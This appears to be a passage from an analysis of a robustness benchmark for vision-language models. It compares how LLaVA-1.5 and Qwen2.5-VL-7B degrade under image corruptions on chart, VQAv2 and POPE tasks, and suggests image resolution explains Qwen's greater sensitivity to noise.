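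These results support the view that robustness is partly independent of clean accuracy. Training can reduce the loss from corruption by more than the change in clean accuracy would suggest, but it mostly improves both. The attack-resistant vision encoder tested by Malik and colleagues shows the independence more clearly because it slightly lowered clean accuracy, but that result may not hold for blur or snow. Conversely, step-by-step prompting in OCR-Robust greatly improved clean accuracy, with no comparably clear change in worst-case retention.

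### A weaker model overtakes a stronger one

In the same experiment, the untreated Qwen2.5-VL-7B baseline loses more than three times as many points as LLaVA-1.5, even though Qwen is far more capable. The paper does not discuss this comparison in its main results. Much of the gap comes from charts and text, where LLaVA has little accuracy to lose. On charts, for example, Qwen falls from 83.0 to an average of 38.6, and LLaVA from 18.1 to 13.6.

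Having more to lose cannot explain what happens on VQAv2, a large set of questions about everyday photographs. Qwen starts ahead and finishes behind under three of the four corruption families:

| VQAv2 score, baseline models | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7 | 82.2 |
| Noise | 69.4 | 58.8 |
| Blur | 67.8 | 65.7 |
| Weather | 71.4 | 73.3 |
| Digital | 70.9 | 69.9 |

The ten-point gap under noise matters most. On POPE, which asks whether an object is present, the two models also score almost the same on clean images (87.0 for LLaVA and 87.2 for Qwen), but under noise LLaVA scores 80.7 and Qwen 72.9.

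Image size may be the reason. This version of LLaVA reduces every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, which averages away some of the noise in a larger photograph. Qwen processes pictures near their original size, so more of the noise reaches its encoder. The larger size helps Qwen read small print on clean images but could make it more vulnerable to noise. Shrinking the noisy photographs to 336 pixels before giving them to Qwen would test this explanation.
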